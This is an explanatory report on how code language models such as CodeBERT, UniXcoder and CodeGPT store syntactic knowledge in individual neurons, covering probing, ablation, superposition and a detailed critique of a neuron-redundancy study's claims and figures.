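# Neurons and Syntactic Knowledge in Code Models

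## What is a neuron in a code model, and what would it mean for it to encode syntax?

A code language model is a neural network trained on large collections of code to predict missing or upcoming pieces. The network represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, and "neuron" usually means one position in such a list. Researchers study where in these lists the model stores its knowledge of syntax, such as the fact that `for` opens a loop in one place and is part of a printed message in another. This knowledge might sit in single neurons, in small sets of them, or be spread thinly across the whole network. Findings are hard to compare because papers differ on which numbers count as neurons and on what a neuron has to do to "encode" something.

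Research in this area mostly uses two families of model, encoders and generative models. Encoders read a whole snippet at once and compute a vector for each piece of text using the text on both sides of it. The best known is CodeBERT, which was trained on code and natural language, largely by filling in hidden words. GraphCodeBERT was also trained on data flow (which value goes where), and UniXcoder on syntax trees and comments. Generative models predict the next piece of text from the preceding text alone. CodeGPT is a small early example with separate Java and Python versions. Larger ones are the code models CodeLlama 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder-1.5B, and the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B. (The number before "B" in a name is the number of adjustable weights, in billions.) OpenAI has also released a small eight-layer model for Python with deliberately sparse connections.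 All of these models have public weights, which researchers need to record the values inside them, and all are small compared with the commercial systems of 2026.

### One line of Python

A tokenizer cuts the line `for i in range(3): print("for")` into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. The exact tokens vary by model, but they are roughly `for`, `i`, `in`, `range`, `(`, `3` and so on. The word `for` occurs twice, once at the start and once between quotation marks.

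Each token has a token type, its lexical class. The opening `for` and `in` are keywords, `i`, `range` and `print` are identifiers, `3` is a number, and the quoted `for` belongs to a string. A construct is something larger, a unit of the language's grammar such as a loop, a function call or an import statement. A parser works out which constructs a program contains and arranges them in an abstract syntax tree, or AST. For this line Python's parser builds the following tree:

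```
For
├── target: Name (i)
├── iter:   Call
│           ├── func: Name (range)
│           └── args: Constant (3)
└── body:   Expr
            └── Call
                ├── func: Name (print)
                └── args: Constant ("for")
```

The tree has no node for the keyword `for` or the colon. The `For` node and everything beneath it represent the loop, which the keyword only signals in the source code. The quoted `for` appears in the tree as the value of a constant.

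So the same token can have two token types, and the same token type can appear in two constructs. In `[i for i in range(3)]`, the `for` is again a keyword, but it belongs to a list comprehension, and the parser produces no `For` node. If a neuron takes a high value at the opening `for`, it might be responding to the token, its type or the construct, and much of the research consists of attempts to distinguish these possibilities.

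A single keyword can enter a code model as two tokens with unrelated vectors. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, points out that OpenCoder's vocabulary has one entry for a `for` at the left margin and another for an indented `for`. Their input vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.056, no higher than that of a random pair.

### Three vectors in one layer

All these models are transformers, stacks of layers with the same internal plan. Follow the opening `for` through one layer. It arrives as a vector *r*, the hidden state, which passes from layer to layer and is also known as the residual stream. An attention block gathers information from other tokens and adds a vector *a* to it. Then comes a feed-forward block, usually called the MLP, which works on this one token's vector alone. In Llama-type models it does the following (leaving out some rescaling steps):

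- *r′* = *r* + *a*
- *h* = φ(*r′W*₁) ⊗ (*r′W*₃)
- *m* = *hW*₂
- new hidden state = *r′* + *m*

The *W*s are matrices of learned weights, φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, and ⊗ multiplies two vectors position by position. The vector *h* is much longer than *r*, and its coordinates are the MLP hidden units. Multiplying *h* by *W*₂ gives the MLP output *m*, which has the same length as the hidden state.

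Researchers have used "neuron" for a coordinate of each of these vectors. The term was already broad in natural-language research, where the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies it to a single dimension of any network component's output. Among studies of code models, *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses hidden-state dimensions from CodeBERT and six other models. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) uses MLP output dimensions from OpenAI's sparse Python model, and *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) does the same for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Wilam's *Calibrated concept profiles*, a few months later, uses hidden units instead. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) has the broadest definition of these code studies, which includes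 activations in both the attention and the feed-forward modules.

| Study | One neuron is | Model | Number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | a hidden-state dimension | CodeBERT and six others | 13 × 768 = 9,984 |
| Wilam, *CSP-Atlas* | an MLP output dimension | sparse Python model | 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 |
| Wilam, *Calibrated concept profiles* | an MLP hidden unit | OpenCoder-1.5B | 24 × 6,144 = 147,456 |
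| Yin and colleagues | an activation in an attention or feed-forward module | Llama 3.1 8B | about 1.5 million |

Researchers who agree that neurons are hidden units can still measure their activity differently. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, use only the factor φ(*r′W*₁) and call a neuron active when it is above zero. For OpenCoder, Wilam uses the whole product *h*. If the other factor in *h* is near zero, a unit can be active by the first measure but contribute almost nothing by the second.

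These differences affect how to interpret a finding. Hidden states are running sums, so dimension 300 after layer 6 is dimension 300 after layer 5 plus what layer 6 added (CodeBERT also rescales the result). The 9,984 neurons that Sharma and colleagues study are therefore the same 768 dimensions at 13 successive stages, and the architecture itself causes a good deal of duplication among them.

There is also reason to doubt that a single hidden-state or output dimension is a natural unit. One could rotate the axes of the hidden state, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get the same predictions from entirely different coordinates. The hidden units do not allow this because φ acts on each of them separately, so they form what is called a privileged basis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of coordinates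 that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The sets they found among hidden units were about 100 times smaller than those among MLP outputs. The task is English grammar, and they offer the privileged basis only as a hypothesis to explain the gap, but the result is still a reason not to read much into one output coordinate of an ordinary model.

OpenAI's sparse model is a partial exception. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes such models, whose training leaves most weights at exactly zero. A rotation would make those weights nonzero, so the axes are no longer arbitrary. In one of the paper's examples, an early MLP block writes to a single hidden-state channel that detects quotation marks, a signal that would separate the two `for`s. Wilam adds in *CSP-Atlas* that most MLP outputs in the released model are zero on any given input, which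 makes it more reasonable to ask which ones are "on".

Researchers must also choose which token to read. Both of Wilam's studies of MLP outputs record only the last token of the prompt, which in the example is the final bracket, on the grounds that attention has gathered information from the whole input by then. The study of OpenCoder reads at the `for` itself. In a generative model, the vector at the opening `for` can't hold information about `i in range(3)`, which comes later, so any sign of a loop there must come from the `for` and the text before it.

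### Readable, selective, used

Suppose a researcher runs the example line through a model and finds a neuron with a value of 4 at the opening `for` and about 0 everywhere else. The neuron may encode loops, but it could also mark the start of a line or the start of the input, since either would produce the same pattern. The pattern is evidence against two other explanations. A neuron for the bare token should also be high at the quoted `for`, and a neuron for keywords in general should also be high at `in`. Even when the property is settled, "this neuron encodes loops" can mean any of three increasingly strong claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

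In the weakest sense, a neuron encodes a property if an observer can read the property from the neuron's activation. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a label such as "keyword". A linear probe computes a score for each class *c*, *s_c* = *w_c* · *x* + *b_c*, where *x* is the vector of activations, and picks the class with the highest score. Training fits the weights *w_c* and the offset *b_c* to tokens with known labels, and accuracy on new tokens measures how well the activations predict the label. The input can be a single neuron's activation, which tests that neuron alone, or the whole vector, in which case the sizes of the weights give a rough ranking of the neurons.

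Probes are known to memorise their training data, and code makes this worse because the same tokens recur so often. If `range` is always an identifier in the training data, the probe can memorise that label without learning anything about syntax. Sharma and colleagues therefore use a control from natural-language research. They assign each distinct token a random class, train another probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity. If accuracy is nearly as high on the random labels, the probe has mostly memorised which label goes with each token.

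A stronger claim is that the neuron responds only to this property. Testing that requires contrasting inputs that differ only in the property. For *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam wrote prompts that contain a keyword but not its construct: the word appears inside a string, in a comment, as a dictionary key, in a printed message, or as part of a longer name, such as `breakdown_count` for `break`. A parser confirmed that the construct was absent. Comparing these prompts with real uses of the construct separates neurons that respond to the construct from neurons that respond to the keyword's letters. No list of contrasts can fully establish the stronger claim, because it covers every possible input. Wilam names docstrings, type annotations and formatted strings as cases that these five categories leave out.

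Researchers must also decide what counts as a neuron "responding". Activations are continuous, and their ordinary range differs between neurons, so a rise of 0.5 may be large for one neuron and trivial for another. To account for this, Wilam's *Calibrated concept profiles* records each neuron's mean μ₀ and spread σ₀ on ordinary code and restates every activation *x* as (*x* − μ₀)/σ₀. Other studies use one cut-off for all neurons, which is simpler but easier to get wrong.

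The strongest claim is that the model uses the neuron for the property when it makes predictions. Probes and contrasts cannot establish this because they only observe the model. Sajjad and colleagues note that probing finds neurons that have learned a concept but doesn't show whether those neurons matter for the model's performance. The test is ablation, in which a researcher replaces the neuron's activation with a fixed value while the model runs and looks at how the output changes. The fixed value may be zero or the neuron's average over a set of inputs. Zero is simpler, but as Arora and colleagues note, it may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal operation, in which case the unusual state causes some of the damage.

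Syntax is convenient for measuring the effect of an ablation because grammar sometimes dictates what comes next. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) measures the model's error at such places, for instance where a loop header is complete and a colon has to follow. If the supposed loop neuron matters, removing it should make the colon after `range(3)` less probable, and by more than removing randomly chosen neurons does. Yin and colleagues therefore compare every ablation with a random one of equal size. Removing the neuron should also leave predictions on unrelated code unchanged. An ablation that meets both conditions is selective, and only a selective ablation is evidence about loops in particular. A neuron whose removal damages every prediction is important but not specific to loops.

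These claims do not always hold together in practice. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam reports that probes distinguish a construct from its out-of-place keyword with more than 97% accuracy, even for constructs where removing the candidate neurons has no measurable effect. The lack of effect could mean that the model does not use those neurons, or that other neurons carry the same information and make up for the loss.

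### One neuron or many

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, for example loops, Java annotations and German text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions in the space of activations.

A made-up example with two neurons and three features shows how that can work.

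| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| loop | 1 | 0 |
| string | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| import | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To score a feature, a linear probe multiplies the two activations by that feature's row and adds the products. When only one feature is present, it scores 1 and the two absent ones score −0.5, so the probe can read all three features from two neurons. When all three are present, their contributions cancel, leaving both activations at zero, and the information is lost. The arrangement works as long as most features are absent most of the time.

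Under a rule that counts only values above zero, like the one Kargaran and colleagues use, neuron 1 responds only to loops. *CSP-Atlas* instead compares a neuron's absolute value with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, neuron 1 responds to all three features and looks useless as a loop detector. Setting neuron 1 to zero reduces the loop score to zero, while the scores for string and import drop only from 1 to about 0.75 when those features are present. On this evidence, neuron 1 is both polysemantic and most important for loops. Import has no neuron of its own and is represented only by a combination of the two neurons.

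Sajjad and colleagues distinguish focused neurons, which each learn a single concept, from group neurons, which represent a concept only in combination. The kind a study finds depends partly on how it trains its probe. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights. One common penalty (L1) pushes most weights to exactly zero and so picks out a few focused neurons, while another (L2) spreads weight over neurons that vary together and so picks out group neurons. Sharma and colleagues use ElasticNet, which combines the two penalties and can find either kind.

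Groups are also much harder to test by ablation. Removing neurons one at a time misses any group whose members can compensate for each other, and testing every combination is impractical because 9,984 neurons already form nearly 50 million pairs. Researchers therefore rank neurons or merge near-duplicates before removing any. Both methods are approximations, and either can miss a group that matters.

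## How few neurons are enough to tell a keyword from an identifier?

In one code model, 29 of the 9,984 neurons were enough to sort Java tokens into keywords, identifiers and four other types about as well as the full set did. Sharma and colleagues selected neurons by ranking them and merging near-duplicates, and concluded that more than 95% are redundant for their tasks. They studied Python in 2023 and Java in a 2024 revision with a new title. Both methods come from research on English text. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) combined them to see how much of two text models, BERT and XLNet, a classifier could do without.

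This evidence that a few neurons hold the model's knowledge of syntax is much weaker than it looks, partly because of what "redundant" means here and partly because of the task.

Sharma and colleagues describe their work as the first neuron-level analysis of code models. *Mining Program Properties From Neural Networks Trained on Source Code Embeddings* had already tested single neurons in autoencoders (networks that learn to compress and rebuild their input) trained on Java programs, so the claim is safer if limited to pretrained language models. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (2022) had also probed such models and found information about syntactic structure and identifiers in them. Sharma and colleagues added the question of how many coordinates a probe needs.

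### Redundancy in text models

Dalvi and colleagues wanted classifiers that were faster to train and run. BERT produces 13 vectors of 768 numbers for every word, and a classifier that uses all of them is slow. They called a neuron redundant if the classifier could do without it, either because it duplicates another neuron or because it is irrelevant to the task. A neuron that is redundant for the classifier may still be essential to the model.

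By this standard they found a great deal of redundancy. Merging correlated neurons removed 85% of BERT's neurons with no loss in average accuracy across their tasks. For labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, 290 neurons reached 94.3%, against 95.7% for all 9,984. For deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, 10 neurons were enough. (They accepted any set that kept at least 97% of the full accuracy.)

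With a strict criterion for merging duplicate neurons, about 95% of the clusters contained neurons from a single layer or adjacent layers, as one would expect of running sums.

### Ranking neurons by their weights

Sharma and colleagues join a token's 13 hidden states into one vector of 9,984 numbers and train a linear probe on it. The probe's class scores *s_c* become probabilities in the usual way, *p_c* = exp(*s_c*) / Σ exp(*s_k*), where the sum runs over all classes. Training then looks for the weights *w* that minimise

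- loss = average of −log *p*(correct class) + λ₁ Σ|*w*| + λ₂ Σ*w*²

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the probe gives the correct class a high probability. The other two are the L1 and L2 penalties of ElasticNet. Sharma and colleagues set both λs to 0.00001, the default from Dalvi and colleagues, and did not tune them. A weight of 1 therefore adds only 0.00002 to the loss.

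Linguistic Correlation Analysis ranks neurons by their weights in the trained probe. The idea is that a neuron with a large positive or negative weight for a class matters to the probe's decision about that class. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) introduced the method for text models in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*. In the Python version of their code study, *Interpreting Pretrained Source-code Models using Neuron Redundancy Analyses*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023) add up the absolute weights for each class and take neurons from the top of the ranking until they account for a chosen share of that total.

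Here is a made-up probe that reads four neurons, with its weights for two of its classes.

| Neuron | Weight for keyword | Share of total | Weight for identifier | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 67% | −1.6 | 40% |
| B | 0.1 | 3% | 1.8 | 45% |
| C | −0.9 | 30% | 0.4 | 10% |
| D | 0.0 | 0% | −0.2 | 5% |

With the share set at 40%, neuron A is enough for keywords and neuron B is enough for identifiers, so A and B are selected. At 80%, keywords require A and C, and identifiers require B and A, so A, B and C are selected. Neuron D is selected only when the share is above 95%. The researcher then trains a new probe on only the selected neurons. If a probe trained on A and B performs as well as the original, C and D are considered redundant.

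If we add a fifth neuron, E, that exactly copies A, the L2 penalty is lowest when the two share the weight equally. Each then gets 1.0 for keywords, or 33% of the total. At the 40% setting, the selection now has to include both, although E adds no information, because the ranking doesn't account for duplicates. The ranking also depends on the scale of each neuron's activations, which is one of several general reasons to be careful with rankings from probes.

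Sharma and colleagues also ranked neurons without a probe. In the Python version, they averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of each class and added up the absolute differences between every pair of classes. This led to similar reductions in the number of neurons. They left open whether the two rankings pick the same neurons.

### Merging duplicates and dropping layers

Correlation clustering groups duplicate neurons. For every pair of neurons, the researchers compute the correlation *r* of their activations over all tokens and define their distance as 1 − |*r*|. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.9 or −0.9 are at distance 0.1, while two with a correlation of 0.2 are at distance 0.8. The distance ignores the sign of the correlation because a linear probe can replace a neuron with a strongly negatively correlated one by flipping the sign of a weight.

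The algorithm starts with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance, until that distance exceeds a threshold. The researchers then randomly choose one neuron to keep from each cluster. The procedure uses no labels. A threshold of 0.1 merges only near-copies, but a threshold of 0.8 can group neurons that have very little in common.

Layer selection is simpler. The researchers train one probe on layer 0, another on layers 0 and 1, another on layers 0 to 2, and so on, and choose the smallest set of layers whose probe comes close enough to the accuracy of the probe trained on all 13. Layer 0 is the embedding layer, the input to the first attention block. Its vector depends only on the token and its position, not on neighbouring tokens.

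The combined procedure picks the lowest layers that suffice, merges correlated neurons within them, ranks the rest by probe weight, and then looks for the smallest top group that matches the full probe. This group is the minimal neuron set, though it is minimal only in a loose sense, because testing every combination is impossible. The reported sizes also come from a short list (9, 19, 29, 49, 99, 199 and so on), so the true minimum for a given ranking could lie anywhere between two entries.

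### Removing the easy tokens

A token in this task is a whole word or symbol of the programming language, even if the model splits it into several pieces. When Sharma and colleagues ran their random-label control on all tokens, CodeBERT's probe had an accuracy of 0.99 on the real classes and 0.77 on the random ones, a selectivity of only 0.22. The result for GraphCodeBERT was almost the same. They therefore removed tokens such as `=` and `)`, whose class is never in doubt, and kept six classes:

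- identifiers
- keywords
- strings
- numbers
- modifiers, such as `static` and `private`
- types, such as `int` and `boolean`

This filtered set has 12,000 training tokens and 2,040 test tokens. On it, CodeBERT's probe scored 0.86 on the real classes and 0.15 on the random ones, which raised its selectivity to 0.71.

Guessing among six equally common classes would give about 0.17, so 0.15 means the probe recalled essentially none of the random labels. That is hard to explain unless almost all the test tokens were absent from the training set. For Python, Sharma and colleagues say that they deleted every token that occurred in both sets, and that they took the training code from web development and the test code from machine learning. No probe can know the random label of a token it has never seen, so the fall from 0.77 to 0.15 shows that the new test prevents memorised labels from helping,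 but not that the probe memorises less. The 0.86 still shows that the vector of an unfamiliar token resembles those of familiar tokens of the same type.

The "before" figures are somewhat doubtful. The 2023 version has the same 0.99 and 0.77 for Python tokens in 44 classes, and the GraphCodeBERT figures also match. The Java version also gives the Python keywords `False` and `await` as examples of Java keywords. The unfiltered row may be left over from the earlier version, but the filtered results differ between the two (0.91 and 0.23 for CodeBERT on Python).

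### Results for seven models

Five of the seven models are trained on code. The other two, BERT and RoBERTa, are encoders trained on English text. The table shows accuracy on the six Java classes and how many neurons, or which layers, each method kept.

| Model | All 9,984 neurons | Ranking alone | Clustering alone | Lowest layers alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.6% | 49: 79.3% | 116: 83.8% | 0–6: 73.9% | 299: 78.3% |
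| RoBERTa | 85.9% | 229: 87.4% | no reduction | 0–3: 85.2% | 299: 85.6% |
| CodeBERT | 88.6% | 409: 87.0% | 7,045: 87.8% | 0–2: 88.6% | 299: 90.1% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 88.4% | 209: 88.5% | no reduction | 0: 88.5% | 599: 89.3% |
| UniXcoder | 84.0% | 29: 83.5% | 4,430: 86.0% | 0: 94.5% | 599: 92.8% |
| CodeGPT (Java) | 85.4% | 369: 82.3% | no reduction | all 13: 82.7% | 299: 87.1% |
| CodeGPT (Python) | 80.3% | 49: 80.1% | 1,102: 83.1% | 0: 79.5% | 49: 87.8% |

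Ranking alone removes between 95.9% and 99.7% of the neurons, so it meets the 95% claim if one accepts a loss of up to 3.2 percentage points. The combined method keeps 599 neurons in each of GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, a reduction of 94.0%, which is slightly below the claimed 95%.

Small differences in this table mean little. The same 9,984 neurons of CodeGPT (Java) scored 85.4% as the baseline, 86.7% when clustering removed nothing and 82.7% when layer selection removed nothing, a spread of four points. The full CodeBERT probe scored 86% in the control experiment and 88.6% here. With 2,040 test tokens, sampling error adds about 1.5 points in either direction. The loss of 1.6 points for CodeBERT's 409 neurons and the gain of 1.4 for RoBERTa's 229 are both within this noise.

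The paper's text and results table give different results for clustering. Sharma and colleagues write that clustering allowed no reduction for UniXcoder and more than 70% for every other model. This report follows the table, in which clustering removed 56% of UniXcoder's neurons and none from GraphCodeBERT, RoBERTa or CodeGPT (Java). Only BERT and CodeGPT (Python) lost more than 70%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on syntax trees may have spread UniXcoder's token information more widely, but they base this on the result in the text, and the table doesn't support it.

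The size of a model's minimal set also depends on the task. On Python, with four classes (names, keywords, strings and numbers), the combined method found sets of 9 to 199 neurons. CodeBERT needed 29 neurons for Python and 299 for Java, while GraphCodeBERT needed 49 and 599. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the small number of classes may explain why their Python sets were smaller than those for English parts of speech. Geometry gives a reason to expect something like this, since a linear probe needs at most five independent directions to separate six classes, no matter how many neurons the model has.

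### What "redundant" means here

The researchers ran the full model in every experiment and gave the probe only some of the neurons' values. The rest of the network helped compute the values of UniXcoder's 29 neurons. Only ablation can show how the model would behave without the other 9,955.

In 2018 Dalvi and colleagues ablated the neurons they had found in two kinds of text model, translation models and language models. According to Sajjad and colleagues' summary, the models were more sensitive to losing the top neurons from a ranking made without labels than to losing those picked for linguistic concepts. The label-free ranking favoured neurons that tracked a word's position, punctuation or conjunctions. A neuron can therefore be useful to a probe for grammatical categories without being among those the model depends on most.

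The 95% figure also depends heavily on how the neurons are counted. A probe that reads only one of the 13 layers already drops 92.3% of them, so reaching 95% only requires cutting that layer's 768 neurons to about 500. Neighbouring layers are also often very similar. Using centred kernel alignment, a measure of how alike two sets of vectors are, Sharma and colleagues found that layers 3 to 11 of both CodeGPT models were nearly interchangeable on the token-tagging data.

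A small minimal set is also compatible with knowledge that is spread across the whole network. Sharma and colleagues report that many different subsets reach the accuracy of the full set. If one group of 29 neurons is enough and another group would have been enough too, then neurons outside the first group also carry the information, but they are redundant once the probe includes the first group. In the extreme case, a network that copied the same information into every neuron would have a minimal set of one. The result shows that a probe doesn't need thousands of neurons together to recognise a token type, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is stored in a particular 5% of neurons.

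Sharma and colleagues use a probe on all the neurons as the baseline and call its score the "oracle" accuracy. For UniXcoder, this probe reached 84.0%, while a probe on layer 0 alone reached 94.5%. The full probe ought to do at least as well, since it includes layer 0 and 12 more layers. Sharma and colleagues think irrelevant neurons may add noise, and they also mention that a reduced set may rely on spurious features. Overfitting is probably part of the explanation, because the full probe has to fit about 60,000 weights (six for each neuron) to 12,000 training tokens under a very light penalty.

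UniXcoder's 29 neurons, the most striking number in the table, match only a baseline that is far from the best available, and they score 11 points below layer 0. The combined method started from layer 0, kept 599 of its 768 dimensions and reached 92.8%. A better summary for this model may be that a small set of neurons does moderately well and a much larger set does very well.

BERT shows a similar pattern. Clustering at a threshold of 0.8 left 116 neurons, and the probe's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 83.8%. At that threshold, the algorithm merges groups whose average correlation may be as low as 0.2, so most of the discarded neurons are very unlikely to have been duplicates of the ones it kept. Accuracy may have risen only because the probe had fewer inputs. A comparison with 116 randomly chosen neurons would help settle this, but the results table doesn't include one for any model.

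### Vocabulary more than grammar

For three models, layer 0 alone was enough to tell keywords from identifiers. This matters more than any of the neuron counts because the vector at layer 0 contains only the token and its position. A probe that succeeds there is using general information about the token, not anything the model has computed from the surrounding code.

The table below gives the same comparison in BERT and includes tasks that do require context. Chunking means finding where phrases begin and end. The grammatical categories in the last row specify how a word combines with its neighbours.

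| Task | Model | Layer 0 alone | All 13 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java token types | GraphCodeBERT | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| Java token types | CodeGPT (Python) | 79.5% | 80.3% |
| Java token types | UniXcoder | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| English parts of speech | BERT | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| English chunking | BERT | 77.5% | 94.6% |
| English grammatical categories | BERT | 70.0% | 90.1% |

The later layers added nothing measurable in these three code models, whereas Dalvi and colleagues found that later layers added between 6 and 20 points on English tasks. For the other four models, layer selection kept more than layer 0, and for CodeGPT (Java) it kept every layer. Context might help those four models, but identical runs differed by four points, so it is hard to be sure.

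Context contributes so little because the labels are token types, which a compiler's scanner assigns by spelling before any parsing. In Java, `static`, `int` and `while` are reserved words, which programmers can't use as names. A number starts with a digit (or a decimal point), a string starts with a quotation mark, and nearly everything else is an identifier. So the tokens that Sharma and colleagues call ambiguous are ambiguous only in that their classes have many members. A reader with a list of Java's reserved words could label almost all of them without seeing the surrounding program.

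In the earlier example, `for i in range(3): print("for")`, a scanner treats the quoted word as the single token `"for"`, quotation marks included. The strings that the study lists as examples, such as `"default"` and `"gzip"`, also include their quotation marks. A probe therefore never has to tell the keyword `for` from the bare word `for` inside a string, which is the case where knowledge of syntax would show. When the model splits a word into pieces, Dalvi and colleagues represent the word by its last piece. If Sharma and colleagues, who adapted their code, did the same, the vector for a string would often be that of its closing quotation mark, which would be an even simpler cue.

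The result is still informative, because the test words were mostly new to the probe and it could not rely on a memorised list. It had to use similarity between words. For example, the vector for `protected` is similar to the one for `private`. The models presumably learned that similarity from seeing the two words in the same positions, so grammar probably shaped the vectors. But the probe reads out information about the word itself, which would be the same wherever the word appeared.

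RoBERTa's score fits this reading. RoBERTa was trained on English text, yet it reached 85.9% on Java token types, ahead of UniXcoder and both CodeGPTs and less than three points behind CodeBERT. BERT scored a much lower 74.6% on the full set, but 83.8% after clustering. If a model with no dedicated training on code can do this well, the task is a poor measure of what such training adds.

### Tasks beyond token types

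The 95% claim also covers three tasks that concern whole snippets. In one of them, code search, the probe classifies whether an English description matches a piece of code. With all neurons, the seven models scored between 46.5% and 54.1%, close to chance for a yes-or-no question. Removing neurons does not reduce accuracy that is already at chance, so the redundancy figures for code search are uninformative. GraphCodeBERT's apparent gain from 46.5% to 53.5% after clustering, on a test of 604 pairs, is a change from slightly below chance to slightly above it.

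In defect detection, the models have to recognise vulnerable C functions. Full-probe accuracy ranged from 48.4% to 66.8%. RoBERTa scored lowest, and its accuracy apparently improved to 57.0% with nine neurons. The results are more solid for clone detection, where the models have to judge whether two pieces of code do the same thing. F1 scores, which reflect both missed clones and false alarms, ranged from 0.72 to 0.83, and for four models the score with nine neurons was within about 0.03 of the score with the full set.

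Sharma and colleagues, however, first fine-tuned the models on each of these tasks, then read a single vector representing the whole input. Dalvi and colleagues found similarly small sets of neurons in fine-tuned text models and suggested that the network learns to condense the necessary information into a few high-level features. Nine neurons may be enough because fine-tuning concentrated the information in them. The result is somewhat useful for building smaller classifiers, but it provides little evidence about where a pretrained model stores syntactic knowledge.

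### After the 2024 revision

Sharma and colleagues published the study in the workshop proceedings of the 2024 Automated Software Engineering conference, according to the dblp bibliography. Two theses from Iowa State University continue the work. In *Redundancy and concept analysis for code models on the token tagging task*, Hu (2024) covers the same seven models and again reports that over 95% of neurons are redundant. The university's repository lists the full text of Hu's master's thesis as under embargo until 15 October 2026. In *Analyzing redundancy in code-trained language models*, Sharma (2024) adds a task from high-performance computing and uses the method to build a more efficient transfer-learning pipeline. Hu and Sharma both worked on the original study, so their theses do not independently confirm its findings.

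The numbers are best read as results about older models. BERT dates from 2018 and UniXcoder, the newest of the seven, from 2022. Sharma and colleagues chose small models partly because they could not feasibly record the activations of several models the size of GPT-4. Research has since moved to larger generative models and to other kinds of neuron. Kargaran and colleagues, for instance, study hidden units in two Llama-based models, where a set of 29 or 409 hidden-state dimensions has no direct counterpart.

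## Do single neurons stand for single token types?

A probe that sorts tokens with 29 neurons might use one neuron for numbers, another for strings and so on, or it might combine all 29 for every decision. The number of neurons doesn't show which, so researchers have also examined neurons individually and found several that respond strongly to one token type. But for ordinary code models, the evidence is mostly lists of the tokens that activate a neuron most. Such lists can't show that the neuron responds to every token of that type, or that it responds to no others. The clearest examples come from a network that OpenAI trained in a way that favours such neurons.

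### Cells for quotes and nesting depth

The search for such neurons began before transformers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained networks to predict the next character of a text, one on *War and Peace* and another on the source code of the Linux kernel. A recurrent network reads one character at a time and carries a memory vector from each character to the next. Each coordinate of that vector is called a cell.

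To find meaningful cells, they coloured each character of a passage by the value of one cell and looked for patterns. In the network trained on the novel, one cell turned on inside quotation marks and off outside them. In the kernel network, one cell turned on inside comments and quoted strings, another turned on inside `if` statements, and a third varied with the nesting depth of an expression. Many other cells showed no pattern they could interpret.

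These cells track a state over a stretch of text instead of marking a type of token. The quote cell has to stay on for the whole string because the network cannot look back at the opening mark. A transformer can look back through attention, so it has less need for such a cell. The evidence is also limited because a coloured passage is a tiny, hand-picked part of the text.

### Neurons that classify whole methods

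Saletta and Ferretti (2023), in *Exploring Neural Dynamics in Source Code Processing Domain*, scored neurons by how well they classify programs. This extended their earlier work on autoencoders in *Mining Program Properties From Neural Networks Trained on Source Code Embeddings*. An embedding algorithm turns each Java method into a vector of 300 numbers. The autoencoder is trained to compress this vector through a layer of 30 neurons and then rebuild it. Saletta and Ferretti tested the 330 neurons in that narrow layer and the two layers after it.

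They used each neuron as a yes-or-no classifier: a method was classified as having the property if the neuron's activation was above a threshold. They tried ten thresholds per neuron and kept the most accurate. The two classes were equally large, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the best neuron's accuracy with two embeddings: doc2vec, which treats code as plain text, and ast2vec, which uses the syntax tree.

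| Property of the method | doc2vec | ast2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 54% | 52% |
| Cyclomatic complexity of 10 or more | 81% | 84% |
| Name contains "test" | 63% | 71% |
| Name contains "daemon" | 70% | 68% |
| Takes an array and returns an array | 64% | 65% |
| Returns an array | 59% | 64% |

The random split shows how well the best of 330 neurons can do by chance. The best neurons beat that on every real property, by far the most on cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of branches and loops plus one. On that property, 39 neurons exceeded 80% with ast2vec, but only one did with doc2vec. The input vectors seem to have supplied much of the information, since ast2vec already includes the syntax tree's structure. Complex methods also tend to be long, so a neuron that tracks length would score well too.

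Saletta and Ferretti also wanted to rank neurons without choosing a property first. For this they used entropy, *H* = Σ *p_i* log(1/*p_i*). They divided the range of activations into 1,000 intervals, and *p_i* is the probability that a neuron's activation falls in interval *i*. A neuron that is always at zero has an entropy of 0, and one whose activations spread evenly over eight intervals has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. Entropy therefore measures how varied a neuron's activations are. (They convert counts to probabilities with a softmax, which, taken literally, makes an interval with five more methods than another about 150 times as probable. This makes the exact values hard to interpret.)

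We cannot tell from high variety whether a neuron has a clear meaning. In the earlier study, Saletta and Ferretti thought neurons of intermediate entropy were the most interesting because they were active for only some methods. The methods that most activated one of these, neuron 148, had related names, but they also all came from the same repository. Saletta and Ferretti read the source code of another group of methods and could not find a shared property. In 2023 they favoured high entropy instead. All the neurons that exceeded 80% on complexity had an entropy above 3, although some other high-entropy neurons did badly.

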